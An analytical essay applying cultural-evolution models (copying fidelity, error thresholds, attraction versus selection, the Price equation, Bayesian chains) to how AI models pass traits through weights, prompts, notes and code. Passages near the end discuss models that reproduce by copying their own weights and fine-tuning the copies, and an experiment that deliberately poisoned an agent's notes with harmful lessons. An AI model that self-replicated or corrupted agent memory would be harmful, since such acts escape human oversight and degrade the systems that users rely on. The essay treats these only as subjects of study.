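The exact figure of 0.5 seems to follow largely from the set-up. Every step either adds a trait or removes one, so the number of traits tends to grow only when losses are less than half of all steps. Lewis and Laland reran the simulation with the four rates varying independently, and loss still mattered most, so that general result depends less on the set-up than the exact figure does. The figure is also a loss rate, not a copying accuracy. They use loss as a stand-in for fidelity because earlier work had shown that traits last exponentially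 longer as copying improves. But larger groups lose traits more slowly at the same accuracy, so the same loss rate can correspond to different accuracies in groups of different sizes.

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, come closer to a threshold for copying fidelity itself. They simulate 50 groups of animals over 200,000 generations. Larger brains raise the risk of death but can hold more useful knowledge, which lowers it. Individuals learn alone or from others, and their reliance on others evolves genetically. An animal taught by another acquires a random amount of knowledge centred on τ times what its teacher knows, so τ measures fidelity. The researchers count a culture as cumulative if a lone learner would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the culture's average level of knowledge.

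If the simulation starts with animals that all learn socially, cumulative culture evolves under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity (τ) exceeds about 0.85. If it starts with animals that all learn alone, which Muthukrishna and colleagues consider more realistic, τ has to be close to 1. The threshold is higher because copying brings little benefit while there is little worth copying. They concede that they "stacked the deck" against social learning by giving some social learners no second chance to learn, so the effect may be exaggerated.

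Knowledge can accumulate at a fidelity of 0.85, even though ten transmissions in a row at that rate would leave only about a fifth of the original. This happens because the amount each learner acquires varies at random, so some learners end up knowing more than their teachers, and later learners may choose the most knowledgeable to learn from. The threshold therefore depends on random variation and choice of teacher as well as on copying. It also concerns genetic evolution, since it marks when a species will evolve to depend on social learning. AI models learn from other models because developers arrange it, so the simulations that begin with social learners are the closer comparison, but even those penalize large brains in ways that have no exact counterpart in software.

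Few measurements exist to compare with these figures. Lewis and Laland knew of no data on the fidelity of different ways of learning. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, report some for simple physical tasks. When people in a chain each resized an image of a handaxe to match the previous person's, the results were consistent with errors of about 3 per cent, roughly the smallest difference in size that the eye can detect. When people made clay figurines, the errors were about 8 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for others. These errors fall on either side of the target, so in theory they make chains diverge without shifting the average size. A τ below 1 instead reduces knowledge at every step, so an error of 15 per cent in a figurine is not equivalent to a fidelity of 0.85.

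### Improvement with little faithful copying

Learning to copy well takes time, which the learner could spend looking for something better. Nakata and Takezawa (2023) simulate this trade-off in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. Their learners explore a network of 60 points in which six goals lie one to six steps from the start, and more distant goals bring larger rewards. Each learner has a fixed number of rounds and spends some of them following its teacher's path and the rest exploring alone.

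Even careful teaching gives imperfect copies in this setup. In a separate test, students followed a path once to a goal five steps away, and only 5.75 per cent of them reached it on their next attempt. More teaching improves the copies but leaves less time to explore. It helps later generations improve when learners have too little time to master the task alone, but when the task is easy for them, they do better by spending more of their time exploring. Cumulative improvement was less likely when teachers always demonstrated the path they rated highest than when they chose their path with some randomness.

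Experiments with people fit this pattern. In one that Nakata and Takezawa describe, chains of participants built paper aeroplanes, and teaching made no significant difference, perhaps because anyone can see how a paper aeroplane works. In another, participants used 13 kinds of material to make baskets for carrying rice, and teaching did improve the baskets over the generations.

*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that accurate learning evolves when learning alone is burdensome and infrequent, and that it is more robust when traits are simple and problems are easy. Accurate copying would then evolve most readily where it contributes least to the accumulation of improvements, which may help explain why many animals learn from each other but few build on what they learn.

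Some researchers doubt that accumulation needs faithful copying. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, cite a chain experiment with visual patterns that rewarded each participant for responding differently from the previous one. The patterns still became more structured. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* suggests that transmission itself might make culture cumulative, without special mental abilities. But greater structure is a weak test of selection, since attraction could produce it if everyone's errors are biased in the same direction. Tools would be a better test, because whether a tool works depends on the world as well as on the people who pass it on.

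Nakawake and Kobayashi had participants design virtual arrowheads and see how well each one worked for hunting. In the second of three rounds, people working alone scored 626 out of a possible 1,000 on average. Those who could see designs better than their own scored 822, while those who could see only worse designs scored 638, barely more than the people working alone. Simulated players did benefit from seeing worse designs, so those designs contained useful information.

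Copying good designs helped, but accurate copying is not the only way to keep an improvement. Derex and colleagues find that technologies can improve without anyone knowing why they work, as long as people selectively copy successful solutions. In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, simulated travellers find better routes over generations without sophisticated communication or thought. The researchers compare them with pigeons, whose routes also improve as new birds replace old ones, but acknowledge that the model does not readily extend to human examples such as language.

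These results conflict less than they seem to, because tasks differ in how much error they tolerate. A traveller can still get home by a slightly wrong route and correct it on the way, but a canoe built slightly wrong may sink. Cognition and Culture's *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club* relates this difference to how many good solutions a problem has. When good solutions are rare and the smallest error ruins them, people have to preserve what they receive, and reconstruction can do little. When good solutions are common and tolerate errors, a rough copy is good enough to start from. The same distinction separates RNA shapes that many sequences produce from those that need an exact sequence.

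People can also adjust how closely they copy, so fidelity can vary even within one learner. Acerbi and Mesoudi cite an experiment in which preschool children imitated more faithfully when an adult presented the actions as a convention than as a means to an end.

### When copying is too good

If copying is perfect and nobody changes anything, selection can still sort the variants that exist at the start. The best of them may take over, but then change stops. Once all the parents are alike, heritability is undefined, because its formula divides by the variance among parents, which is zero.

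Selection tends to favor more accurate copying of genes because mutations that affect an organism are more often harmful than helpful. The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed in 2010 that accuracy stops improving when the remaining gain is too small to outweigh chance. On this view, errors persist because selection is too weak to remove them, not because it preserves them for future evolution.

Bull and colleagues describe antiviral drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate until harmful mutations overwhelm it, and others that lower the rate so that the virus cannot evolve resistance. Viruses survive across a wide range of rates between these extremes. Eigen's model covers only the upper limit, because it treats mutation only as harmful and leaves out its role in producing improvements.

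Too much fidelity can have a similar effect on culture. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, argue that better transmission supports more complex culture but can also make people more alike, leaving them fewer ideas to combine. They borrow the concept of evolvability from biology, where it means the capacity to produce new adaptive variants. A group that is perfectly suited to present conditions may have no variants that would work when conditions change, so some less successful variants can be worth keeping.

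These opposing limits would confine AI models to a narrow range of copying fidelity if copying errors were their only source of variation, as they are in Eigen's model. There, the same errors that produce improvements also destroy earlier ones, so a higher error rate increases both effects. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, modification is a separate step, and the old version can survive alongside the new. An engineer can do the same by copying a model's weights exactly, fine-tuning one of the copies and keeping whichever version works better, so evolution can continue even when copying is perfect.

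### Fidelity depends on the grain of description

Using any of these thresholds requires a researcher to measure how accurate a copy is, and the result depends on which features are compared. Someone who retells a story may keep the whole plot but none of the original sentences, so the retelling would count as a perfect copy of the plot even though it failed to copy the wording.

Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, call this the grain problem. The grain of a description is how finely the researcher distinguishes variants. In their illustration, learners' versions of a trait scatter around the teacher's in a bell curve. With the learners' behaviour unchanged, a learner's version has a 33 per cent chance of falling in the teacher's class if the researcher divides the range into five classes, 68 per cent with three classes, and 95 per cent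 if the researcher asks only whether the trait is present.

Copying a trait faithfully in fine detail guarantees that its coarser features are copied too, but not the reverse. A potter who reproduces a particular shade of red has necessarily reproduced red, but another potter could reproduce red and get the shade wrong. Charbonneau and Bourrat illustrate this with a fresco of Christ and an amateur's restoration of it. The two look much alike as mosaics of large squares, but the likeness disappears as the squares shrink.

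Charbonneau and Bourrat accuse advocates of memes of exploiting the choice of how coarsely to describe a trait. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats knowing how to make pasta as one meme, whatever the shape or recipe, because people who learn it hardly ever end up baking a cake by mistake. Charbonneau and Bourrat reply that any transmission looks perfect if it is described coarsely enough, so no evidence could count against copying. The same choice can make selection seem to appear or vanish, because selection needs heritable differences and the level of detail determines which differences are counted.

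Biology largely avoids this problem because cells copy DNA letter by letter, which fixes the grain at which fidelity ultimately matters. Bourrat and Charbonneau (2022) argue that culture has no equivalent, because nobody can separate cultural genes from the traits they produce. Charbonneau and Bourrat allow that humans may still copy more faithfully than chimpanzees at every grain. But that would only describe a difference between the species, and they think the difference itself needs explaining. Charbonneau's *Understanding Cultural Fidelity* challenges the wider idea that high fidelity explains why only human culture accumulates.

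The grain problem does not make the error threshold arbitrary, as long as the accuracy q, the length L and the advantage s all refer to the same description. Suppose a story has ten plot points, each with a 98 per cent chance of surviving a retelling. The whole plot then survives 82 per cent of the time, so it can persist if people retell it 1.3 times as often as its rivals. If the same story has 1,000 words and each survives 90 per cent of the time, an exact copy will practically never occur, and no realistic advantage could preserve the wording.

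Both calculations are correct, but the first is the relevant one if people pick stories for their plots. A sensible level of detail for measuring fidelity is therefore the one at which differences affect how many copies get made, and that depends on who or what is choosing. If users keep a model because its answers are brief, a student model that matches its teacher's average length has inherited what matters, even if it never repeats any of the teacher's sentences. If they keep it because they use it for a long procedure in which every step must be right, the same student may have inherited nothing of value.

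A figure such as 0.85 therefore cannot serve as a general threshold for AI. A file of weights has a natural unit, the individual number, much as DNA has its letters. But users choose between models by their behaviour, and many small differences in the numbers may not change it. Text passed between models doesn't have even that natural unit. To find out whether a trait is above its threshold, researchers have to fix one description of it, then measure how accurately it is passed on and how much it affects the number of copies. They also have to count the parts that must survive together, which is feasible for a program or a procedure but much harder for a trait such as politeness.

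## What selection and attraction each predict

A trait that stays below its error threshold can survive under selection, but it may have spread another way. Receivers may have turned other variants into it, or it may have become common by chance. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, treats selection and "biased transformation" (attraction in the narrow sense) as separate dynamics of cultural change. Both can act on the same population at once.

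Suppose some AI models open every answer with a summary (type A) and the rest never do (type B). Each model trains one successor. An A model's successor is type A with probability 0.9, and a B model's successor is type A with probability 0.02.

### The causal matrix

Claidière and colleagues describe such a population with an evolutionary causal matrix. Each row stands for a type at one time step, and each column for a type at the next. Each entry is the average number of items of the column's type that one item of the row's type adds.

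| | A at the next step | B at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B now | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If p is A's share of the population, its next share is 0.9p + 0.02(1 − p). The share stops changing when A loses as many students to B as it gains, so 0.1p = 0.02(1 − p) and p = 1/6, whatever the starting share. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) shows that, for any two types, a type's final share is the rate of conversion into it divided by the sum of the two conversion rates. Nine in ten students of A models are themselves A, yet A ends up as a small minority because A models lose 10% of their students to B, while B models lose only 2% of theirs to A.

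The starting share of A affects the path to the end point. If every model is A at first, A's share is still 40 per cent after ten steps and 23 per cent after twenty. If none is, A's share is 12 per cent after ten steps and 15 per cent after twenty. Each step shrinks the distance to the end point to 0.88 of its previous value (1 − 0.1 − 0.02). The heritability of the trait is also 0.88, because the share of students with A differs by 0.9 − 0.02 between A and B parents. High heritability therefore slows convergence but does not prevent it.

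Now suppose that users like summaries, so developers train two successors from each A model and one from each B model. The entries in A's row double to 1.8 and 0.2, and A's next share becomes

(1.8p + 0.02(1 − p)) / (1 + p)

where 1 + p is the average number of successors per model. A now settles at 80 per cent, again from any start. A smaller advantage does much less. If each A model has only 9 per cent more successors than a B model, A settles at 30 per cent.

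The matrix's diagonal entries, 1.8 and 0.98, are the replacement rates that determine Eigen's error threshold. Claidière and colleagues illustrate ordinary Darwinian selection with a matrix that has 4 and 5 on the diagonal and 0.001 everywhere else, and the type with 5 takes over.

A matrix can also describe influences that have little to do with parenthood. If each item adds one of its own type and subtracts 0.1 of the other, a 60 per cent majority grows to 62 per cent in one step, as might happen when people conform. If each item instead adds 0.1 of the other type, the majority shrinks to 58 per cent. Claidière and colleagues compare the second case to a two-party system in which each party also drives voters to its rival.

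In their matrix for a folktale, the diagonal is empty because memories produce only tellings and tellings produce only memories. A remembered tale leads to six tellings, and each telling adds a fifth of a memory, because listeners need to hear the tale about five times to remember it. Training models on generated text has the same structure, since weights produce text and text produces weights. One can follow only the weights or only the text, but then whatever happens in the other stage becomes an unexplained feature of transmission.

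Claidière and colleagues offer the matrix as a sketch rather than a finished model. Researchers can use it to work out what follows from a set of entries, but they still have to find out what the entries are.

### The Price equation

We can't fill in the matrix from the shares of the types at successive steps alone. Suppose that A's share rises from 50 to 60.7 per cent in one step. This could happen in the population where A models have two successors each, in one with perfect copying where each A model has 1.54 times as many successors as each B model, or in one where all models have equal numbers of successors and 21 per cent of B's students turn into A.

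Researchers can tell these cases apart with the Price equation, which Henrich and Boyd applied to beliefs about the moon. The equation, divided by the average number of successors, w̄, splits the change in a trait's average value into a selection term, Cov(w, x) / w̄, and a transmission term, E(w Δx) / w̄.

Each A model has x = 1 and each B model has x = 0, so the average x̄ is A's share. If there are equal numbers of each at the start, and each A model has two successors (w = 2) and each B model has one (w = 1), then the average w̄ is 1.5 and the covariance of w and x is 0.25. The selection term is therefore 0.25 / 1.5, or about +0.167.

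For the transmission term, each A model has two students, which score 0.1 lower than it on average, and each B model has one, which scores 0.02 higher. The total change is −0.2 per A model and 0.02 per B model, which averages to −0.09. Dividing by 1.5, the mean number of students per model, gives −0.060. Adding the selection term gives a rise of 0.107 in A's share, from 50 to 60.7 per cent. The transmission term would be zero if copying were perfect, and the selection term would be zero if all models had the same number of successors.

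When A reaches its resting share of 80 per cent, the two terms are +0.087 and −0.087. They cancel, much as selection and transmission do in Brandon's example of wealth, so A's share stays the same although both processes are still strong. A stable share is therefore not evidence that selection has stopped.

Random copying errors, like those in the clay figurines, cancel out on average, so only errors biased in one direction contribute to the transmission term.

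Using the equation requires a record of which individuals descend from which and how many descendants each one has, and researchers seldom have such a record for culture. Nettle and his long-standing collaborator Melissa Bateson have learned from each other, for example, so she is one of her own cultural grandparents. Agents that read each other's messages would present the same difficulty. Having many parents is easier to handle, since researchers can weight each parent by its influence and, instead of counting an individual's offspring, add up its influence on the next generation.

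Without such records, even a clear trend can be ambiguous. In a study that Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss, Morin found that portrait painters increasingly showed sitters looking straight at the viewer. Individual painters did not change their habits, so the change came from new painters replacing old ones. But the newcomers may have altered their teachers' style, or they may have chosen direct-gaze paintings as their models. Morin thought both had probably happened.

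The matrix and the Price equation can also classify the same case differently, because Claidière and colleagues count only descendants of the same type as reproductive success, while the Price equation counts all descendants. Claidière and colleagues give the two pronunciations of "data" equal diagonal entries of 5. Each use of "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while each use of "day-ta" leads to 0.1 uses of "dar-ta", and "day-ta" ends up with 86 per cent of uses. Counting all descendants gives "dar-ta" nine and "day-ta" 5.1, so in the Price equation selection favours "dar-ta", but transmission outweighs it.

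### Chains of Bayesian learners

Griffiths and Kalish show how conversion rates like those in the example can arise from what learners expect. In their model, each learner sees data that the previous learner produced, forms a hypothesis about where the data came from, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Learners weigh hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability that the learner gives hypothesis h before seeing the data d, and P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. *Model 16*, an online tutorial on such chains, illustrates the rule with possible causes of a headache. The priors are 0.4 for dehydration, 0.1 for a brain tumour and 0.5 for indigestion, and the chances that each would cause a headache are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance and rescaling the results to add up to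 one gives posteriors of about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10.

A learner who samples adopts each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior probability, which is about three in four for dehydration. Griffiths and Kalish prove that if all learners sample, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability further down the chain, whatever the first learner saw.

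The proof has two steps. Suppose first that one learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The data she produces then appear as often as the next learner expects, with probability P(d). Summed over all possible data, the chance that the next learner adopts hypothesis h is

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to one. So once a chain has reached the prior, it stays there. The second step uses a standard result about chains of random steps: if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not just cycle, it has only one such resting distribution and approaches it from any start.

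The summaries example fits this model exactly. Suppose a teacher's output is equally compatible with both types 12 per cent of the time and otherwise identifies the teacher's type with certainty. A student that gets the ambiguous output falls back on its prior, which is 1/6 for A and 5/6 for B. The student of an A model becomes B with probability 0.12 × 5/6 = 0.1, and the student of a B model becomes A with probability 0.12 × 1/6 = 0.02. A's share therefore settles at 1/6, its prior probability.

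Better data slow the approach to this end point but do not change it. If only 1.2 per cent of outputs were ambiguous, A would still settle at 1/6, but covering half the distance would take 57 steps instead of about five. Griffiths and Kalish found the same in a simulation where learners chose among 260 miniature languages after seeing between one and ten examples. More examples made each language last longer, but learners still used each one about as often as expected from its prior.

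The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- All learners share the same prior and produce data in the same way.
- Each learner knows how likely each hypothesis is to produce given data.
- Each learns from one predecessor, or from a random member of a large population.
- No hypothesis helps its holders to gain more learners.

In the equation Griffiths and Kalish use for large populations, the number of learners each speaker attracts can vary with the language. If speakers of every language attract the same number, the population settles at the prior. Doubling the number for A in the example moves the end point from 17 to 80 per cent.

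Sampling is the most delicate assumption. If learners instead always adopt the most probable hypothesis, a student who gets ambiguous output always becomes B, and A eventually disappears. More generally, a slight preference among such learners can lead nearly all of them to the same hypothesis. Suppose two languages agree on half of all cases and speakers make errors 5 per cent of the time. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the favoured language ends up with 95 per cent of learners whether its prior is 0.51 or 0.9. We can then infer from the end point which way the learners lean, but not how strongly. This matters for AI because, as Griffiths and Kalish note, one can interpret the usual method of training neural networks as a search for the most probable hypothesis.

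Language models are not literally Bayesian learners either. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained models on their own output. They call the match with Bayesian learning "an empirically motivated structural correspondence" because nobody has established when fine-tuning approximates sampling from a posterior. They restarted each generation from the same base model so that every learner would have the same prior. If developers instead fine-tune each model from the previous one, the prior is also inherited and can change between generations.

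Even so, small neural networks pull a chain toward what they learn easily. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes simulations in which 300 generations of ten networks learned the meanings of invented words like "many" and "few". In human languages, such words nearly always support inferences in one direction. For example, if many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. "An even number of" supports inferences in neither direction, and no known language has a simple word for it. The chains started from random meanings, which almost never have this property, and under many settings they reached meanings that had it almost completely.

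### Five signatures

Researchers can test these models on a population or a chain. A filter here is any rule someone uses to keep some variants and discard others.

| What researchers examine | Selection alone | Attraction alone | Drift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that start from different forms | Converge only if each contains the favoured variant | Converge | Do not converge |
| Variants that leave equal numbers of copies | No directed change | Directed change | No directed change |
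| Two offspring of one parent | No more alike than parent and child | More alike than parent and child, if the pull is strong | No more alike than parent and child |
| A population with only one variant | No response | Response, unless the variant is already the attractor | No response |
| Removal of a filter | Directed change stops | Directed change continues | Nothing directed to stop |

Lines that start with different traits can take time to converge. With the example's conversion rates, a line that starts as A has a 73 per cent chance of being A after three steps, against 5 per cent for a line that starts as B. A researcher who stopped there might conclude that the trait is simply copied. Lines can also fail to converge because there are several attractors, as in the moon model. Acerbi and Mesoudi add that where a task has several solutions, trial and error may lead different people to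 different ones.

Convergence alone does not rule out selection, since a population with the doubled successors also reaches 80 per cent from any start. The clearest test begins with lines that all lack the final form, so there is nothing for selection to favour. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe such an experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which the first people in each chain learned invented words randomly paired with shades of colour. Over 13 generations, the words came to divide the colours much as real languages do.

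When each member of a transmission chain has exactly one successor, every version is copied equally often, so the selection term is zero by design. *What is cultural evolution like?* concludes that any order that emerges in these experiments, such as regular grammar or a steady beat, must come entirely from how participants change the material. The experiments therefore show that attraction can produce structure, but not how much it contributes when people can also choose whom to learn from.

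Suppose a teacher model writes 400-word answers and has two students. A pull toward 200 words moves each student halfway there, to 300, and each then misses 300 by a random amount, typically 50 words. Each student typically differs from the teacher by about 112 words (the square root of 100² + 50²), but the students differ from each other by only about 71 (the square root of 50² + 50²). Without the pull, each student would typically differ from the teacher by 50 words, and the students would still differ from each other by about 71. Two students of the same teacher are therefore more alike than student and teacher only when the pull shifts them by more than the typical random error.

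This test can miss weak attraction. In the summaries example, an A model and its student match 90 per cent of the time, while two of its students match each other only 82 per cent of the time, even though attraction is at work. With two types, siblings match more often than parent and child only if more than half the students convert. The test can also give false positives, because two students trained on the same sample of a teacher's output share any accidents in that sample. Each student therefore needs its own sample.

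**Exhausted variation.** Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that selection depends on how much variation a population has, while individual transformation does not. If A models have twice as many successors as B models, selection raises A's share by 16.7 percentage points when the types are equally common, but by only half a point when A already has 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, transmission lowers A's share by almost ten points. Transmission would have no net effect in a population already at an attractor, so the test needs a uniform population some way from the expected end point.

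Selection and attraction predict different results when a filter is removed. If copying is perfect and developers stop favouring A when it has reached 60 per cent, it stays at about 60 per cent. With the conversion rates of the example, A falls from the 80 per cent at which it had settled under the filter to 73 per cent after one step and 34 per cent after ten. A fall like this shows that the filter had been keeping the trait common despite attraction. Dropping a filter also changes how much material gets through, so Guo and colleagues compared one that kept the best-scoring 70 per cent of a model's texts with one that kept a random 70 per cent.

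### What can mislead

Drift can look like a directional trend in a single chain. In one chain in *Model 16*, simulated learners with no preference between two word orders each produced ten sentences. The number of sentences using one of the orders was 8, 9, 5, 7, 3, 2 and 7 for successive learners. Someone who saw only the second to sixth learners might infer a decline. The tutorial therefore averages over 10,000 chains.

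Chance also changes A's share, especially in small populations. If 100 students each learn from a random model in a population that is half A, chance alone typically moves A's share by about five percentage points, while the pull of transmission in the example moves it by only four. With 10,000 students, chance typically moves it by half a point. The Price equation uses the number of successors that models actually had, so if A models have more by luck, the luck appears in the selection term. Separating luck from selection requires repeated runs or independent evidence of why some variants get more learners.

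Models that inherit a trait from a common ancestor can look as if they converged on it independently. If fifty models with the same odd habit all descend from one base model that already had it, they amount to a single observation, so researchers need to count separate origins instead of individual models. In experiments, lines that start from different texts but use the same model share that model's dispositions, so their convergence shows where that model pulls texts, not where language models in general do.

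The same preference can also affect both which traits are chosen and how they change in copying. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a study by Eriksson and Coultas of urban legends that were disgusting to varying degrees. Disgusting elements survived better than others when people retold the stories along a chain, and people also favoured disgust when they could only choose which stories to read and pass on unchanged. Less disgusting material had vanished by the end of the chains that allowed only choice, but some was left after retelling, so Acerbi and Mesoudi think that selection had the larger effect. That comparison is rough because the two tasks differ. If a language model picks the best of several drafts and then rewrites it, its preferences would also affect both steps, so removing the choice would stop only part of the change.

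Finally, whether the Price equation counts a change as selection or transformation can depend on the unit researchers choose. In another experiment that Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss, people passed several stories along a chain. Stories about social life survived almost intact, while the others virtually disappeared. If the people are the units, each has one successor, so the selection term is zero and the change is a transformation of what people know. If the stories are the units, the social ones leave descendants and the others do not, so the change is selection. Similarly, when a chain of language models summarises a document, selection cannot occur among the models, but it can occur among the sentences.

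## Files copied exactly: weights, prompts and code

The summaries example assumed that one in ten students of an A model turns into a B model. When a computer copies a file of weights, a prompt or a program, that rate is practically zero. Hardware makes errors, but software catches them before anyone uses the copy.

### How a copy stays exact

Most experiments in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3.1, a downloadable language model with 671 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, the file holds 10.7 trillion bits. If a computer copied bits only as accurately as cells copy DNA, with about one error in ten billion, each copy would contain about a thousand wrong bits. By Eigen's formula with s = 2, selection at that error rate could maintain an exact sequence of at most 6.9 billion bits, and this file is about 1,500 times longer.

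Checksums let software detect copying errors and correct them. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one bit almost certainly changes it. The sender supplies the checksum with the file, and the receiver recalculates it from the copy and fetches the data again if the two numbers differ. Software can do this piece by piece. If a file were copied in 1.3 million pieces of a million bytes each, with the error rate of DNA, the computer would have to resend about a thousand pieces. With a 256-bit checksum, a damaged piece has roughly one chance in 10^77 of passing by accident.

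The student in the lecture also removed an error, but she did it by falling back on a spelling she already knew. A checksum holds no information about what a good file looks like. When the checksum doesn't match, the receiver copies the file from the source again. This removes errors without pulling the copy toward any particular form, and it preserves harmful quirks in the weights as well as useful ones.

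Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model that reproduces by copying its own weights file cannot evolve, because perfect copies supply no variation. He adds that selection usually lowers mutation rates, so a replicator able to copy itself perfectly would end up doing so. The conclusion that such a model cannot evolve holds only where copying is the sole source of variation. Hintze himself lists, but does not test, another mode of reproduction in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy.

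### Where the variation comes from

Fine-tuning is the most obvious source of change. It either alters the copied weights or leaves them alone and stores the changes in an adapter. People and models also edit prompts and programs directly.

Merging also produces new variants, but averaging weights resembles the blending inheritance that Jenkin thought fatal to Darwin's theory. Each time an engineer averages a fine-tuned model with the unmodified original, the weight changes from fine-tuning shrink by half. The behaviour those changes produced might fade faster or more slowly than the changes themselves. Unlike a breeder of blending animals, the engineer can go back to the unmerged file.

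Engineers also round weights to lower precision, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. With four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values and the DeepSeek file shrinks to a quarter of its size. If the permitted values are 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and so on, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.25. Rounding it again leaves it at 0.25, so the damage does not build up over later copies as copying errors would. But rounding can erase differences between related models. If light fine-tuning had moved that weight from 0.237 to 0.241, both versions would round to 0.25.

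### The same file, a different trait

Copying a file exactly guarantees an exact copy of the trait only if everything around the file also stays the same, including settings such as temperature. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a score z, and software then picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/τ), where τ is the temperature, chosen by the operator. If there are two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the less likely one comes up 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 2 per cent at 0.5 and 27 per cent at 2. A habit that depends on that token could therefore be rare in one copy of a model and common in another with identical weights.

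Changing the prompt can also change a model's performance. With standard instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 63.7 per cent of the ordinary test tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps such as email. When its prompt included a file of notes from earlier tasks, the model completed 76.2 per cent with the same weights.

The clearest figures for programs come from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a coding agent's code and tests the results on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The team then ran the starting code and the best evolved code, both unchanged, with models that had not been used to score agents during the search. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

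| Benchmark | Model running the code | Starting code | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

Jenny Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. On SWE-bench they do, although the 30-point advantage shrinks to 10 points with one model and grows to 40 with another. On Polyglot, the advantage falls from 16.5 points to little more than one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer choosing between the two programs with that model would hardly have noticed the difference, so selection for the newer code would have been very weak.

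### Editing notes and rewriting them

An agent's notes can pass from one task to the next in two ways. Software can copy the file while a model adds or changes a few lines, or a model can read the old file and write a complete new one. In the second case, the model reconstructs the notes instead of copying them, even though the result is still a file.

Qizheng Zhang and colleagues tested an existing method called Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. In this method, the model rewrites all of its notes at every step. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it reached with no notes. The team calls this context collapse.

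That is one episode, but the team also ran a controlled comparison. In their system, one model call extracts lessons from each attempt, and another turns them into short entries with identification numbers. An ordinary program, not a language model, then adds these entries to the file. Older entries stay word for word unless the program merges near-duplicates or prunes the file for length. The agent completed 76.2 per cent of tasks with these small edits and 67.3 per cent when the team switched them off but kept the rest of the system. Most of the 12.5-point gain over having no notes therefore depended on preserving the file.

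Keeping notes intact also keeps any bad advice in them. On a task of labelling figures in financial documents, the team had a model write harmful lessons. When it did so at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent without notes and 78.3 per cent for the uncorrupted system. When it did so at one step in five, accuracy was 76.1 per cent. Good entries can apparently outweigh a fair number of bad ones in the same file.

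Rewriting may also pull prompts toward a common form. The same paper describes work by Gao and colleagues on methods that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to improve it. When used to find prompts that would make a model write software tests, these methods kept producing nearly the same instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Short, generic wording looks like an attractor here, but the methods also choose among candidate prompts, so selection may have contributed.

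How much detail the notes need depends on the task. Capping them at 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000 did not hurt performance on the financial task, and Qizheng Zhang and colleagues think that a number puzzle such as Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule. An agent that operates many apps needs dozens of particular facts about them, and a summary that keeps only the gist loses most of these. The notes for such an agent therefore have a much larger L in the error threshold.

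### Search over stored programs

Several systems combine exact copying with deliberate change and a test. The best known is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. A user supplies a starting program, which may be crude, and a function that scores any program. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. Software draws a parent program and several others from a database and puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
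2. A language model proposes changes. Each one quotes a passage of the parent's code exactly and gives its replacement.
3. Software makes the substitutions and copies everything else unchanged.
4. Software runs and scores the new program, and promising ones go into the database.

The database is designed to keep varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, partly by letting separate populations evolve side by side. In systems like this, as Hintze points out, the language model supplies the mutations but does not itself reproduce, so the lineage consists of programs.

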